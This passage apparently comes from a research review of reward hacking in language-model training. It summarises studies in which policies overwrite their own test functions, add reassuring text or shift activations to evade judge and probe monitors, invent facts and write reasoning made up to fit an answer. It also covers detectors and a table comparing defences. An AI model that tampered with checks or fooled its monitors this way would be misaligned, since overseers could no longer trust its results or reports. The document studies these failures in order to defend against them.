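The task suited the method because software supplied the true labels and the main error was copying a hint, so a few audits revealed most of what the policy had to unlearn. If the verifier accepted many unrelated kinds of error, the method would need more audits. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error and that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The method would also be hard to scale. In a run as large as the one in *DeepSeekMath*, with half of the responses accepted, auditing a quarter of those would take more than a million labels.

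### Monitors that change the reward

A monitor is a second model used to detect signs of gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel only to measure gaming and to test a signal for stopping training early. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors to change training, either by lowering the reward of a flagged response or by dropping it from the update, which they call screening. Some of their monitors were language-model judges, and others were probes, small classifiers that take the policy's internal activations as input instead of its text.

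Researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, with ten random seeds for each setting. In the coding environment, the policy could overwrite the function that ran its tests. Although this is tampering, they studied how a policy evades a monitor in most detail there. Simple penalties from judges or probes failed in most runs. The policy kept overwriting the tests and began to add reassuring text. The share of exploits with explanations after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share with labelled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes (about −0.03), so these additions probably explain little of the evasion.

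The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict these failures. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. With the simulated 90% monitor, overwriting the tests received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Four real judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less of it during training. In runs where the policy learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%.

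Stronger penalties reduced gaming more but also led the policy to evade detection more. Against probes, the policy learned to shift its internal activations so that the same behaviour scored lower. Screening prevented this shift, though the policy could still exploit responses that the probe had misjudged from the start. With one very strong penalty, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Easier problems reduced gaming even without a monitor. The policy learned to overwrite its tests in all runs on the hardest set and in 60% on the easiest, probably because honest work earned rewards more often on easier problems.

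The other two environments are closer to extracted metrics. In one, the policy wrote biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, the share that were true, and overall quality. It learned to invent facts, because the reward for detail outweighed the reward lost through inaccuracy. A simple judge penalty made no difference. Wong and colleagues then used a more capable judge, lowered its threshold for flagging a response and added easier subjects. With these changes, the rate of gaming was 86.2 percentage points lower than in training without a monitor. An improved probe lowered it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those the policy produced.

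In the last environment, patients suggested a diagnosis and the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a wrong one. Improved judges and probes both cut undue agreement by more than 22 points, to about the level seen in training without the loophole.

These results weaken the case for keeping monitors out of the reward, but do not overturn it. Wong and colleagues can tell when a monitor has failed because they know what their policies do wrong and can count it, which developers facing an unknown exploit could not do. Wong and colleagues also caution that none of their methods stopped gaming completely without some loss of performance. For the biographies, giving less credit for detail might have fixed the problem with less compute than running a large judge on every response.

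### In evaluation

Some tests look for signs of gaming in a model's outputs without needing a correct answer. The Evaluator Stress Test, from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checks whether a high score depends on presentation. Software makes five versions of a response with the same content in a different format, for instance with bullet points turned into paragraphs. It makes five more that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. A judge scores them all. If F is the average drop in score when the format changes and C is the average drop when the content changes, the test computes

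G = F / (F + C)

(plus a tiny constant in the denominator) and flags the response when G exceeds a threshold chosen on labelled examples.

In one of the paper's examples, a clear and concise summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G is about 0.35. A repetitive response full of headings had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G is about 1.63. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but this is true only if neither drop is negative.

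The best-known result, a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, comes from reinforcement learning in video games, simulated robots and grid worlds. That test changed details such as the physics settings and used 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. On 1,200 labelled comparisons of language-model responses, the reported overall precision was 74.2% and the recall 78.6%. The same figures are reported for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, and the other seven were lower, so the true overall precision must be below 74.2%. Even at the reported rates, a sample of 1,000 responses in which 171 were gamed, the same share as in the study, would produce about 134 correct flags, 47 false alarms and 37 misses.

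In runs with ten checkpoints, the test flagged problems a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. It added 2.1% to 4.2% to the computation. Precision fell to 65.9% when an attacker knew how the test worked. The format part of the test would not detect padding with true but irrelevant claims, because such claims do not depend on bullet points or headings.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. Its method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. It plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept and computes the area under the curve. The area is about 0.2 for a model that can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning, and about 0.9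 for one that copies a leaked answer and can earn the reward after 10%. TRACE counts a response as gamed if its area is larger than the untrained model's average. The method is the early-answering measure of faithfulness applied to single responses, except that it checks whether the early answer earns the reward rather than whether it matches the original answer.

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and coding problems. One disguised the right answer as the problem's ID number, and another made the checker accept any negative number. To identify gamed responses, they gave the model a wrong hint or removed the loophole from the checker. In one mathematics test with leaked answers, their detector, TRACE, reached an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In the corresponding coding test, TRACE scored about 0.6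 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored below 0.1. The written reasoning often looked sound because the model being tested had made it up to fit an answer it already had.

TRACE assumes that the untrained model does not game the reward and that gaming takes less effort than honest work. A model that has memorised an answer would also earn the reward early, and flagging it would be a false alarm unless designers want the reasoning to produce the answer. TRACE cannot score a response without written reasoning, and one of the smaller models stopped writing any once it had learned a coding loophole. TRACE is also poorly suited to biographies and radiology reports, because their reward depends on the whole text and not on an answer the model can give early.

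### How much testing the defences have had

Gupta and Joshi found that only seven of the studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. In two of the seven, the exploit was overwriting the grader, so only five concern what the model writes. The experiments by Moya and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues are not among the seven, and each used a single small language model. Corrections for known error rates, such as the ones Cai and colleagues added to GRPO, have not been tested this way. Gupta and Joshi also found no defence shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

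| Defence | Error tested | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing the checker | Bugs planted in simple checkers | Repairs removed every false positive found; no language model trained | An ordinary computer and a stricter checker |
| Sampling the untrained model | Incomplete unit tests | Predicted where undeserved rewards would occur (rank correlation 0.80) | 16 solutions per problem and better tests |
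| Attacking and repairing tests | Tests that accept wrong patches | Working tests against 290 of 324 wrong repairs; no policy trained on them | Model calls and a trusted patch for each task |
| Renaming test in the reward | Lists of labels in place of a rule | Gap near zero, compared with about 3.5 points out of 10 | A second check of each response |
| Retraining the judge | Empty responses and short phrases | Mean false positives cut from 655 to 42; new exploits still found | A search for exploits and fine-tuning of the judge |
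| Correction from audits | Copying a flawed hint | 95.2% of responses correct, compared with 2.2% | Trusted labels for a quarter of accepted responses |
| Improved judge as monitor | Invented facts in biographies | Gaming down by 86.2 percentage points | A large model reads every response |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Scores that depend on format | Precision of at most 74.2% on language models | 2.1% to 4.2% more computation |
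| Measuring reasoning effort | Planted hints and checker loopholes | F1 near 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in coding with leaked answers | Repeated answers from shortened reasoning |
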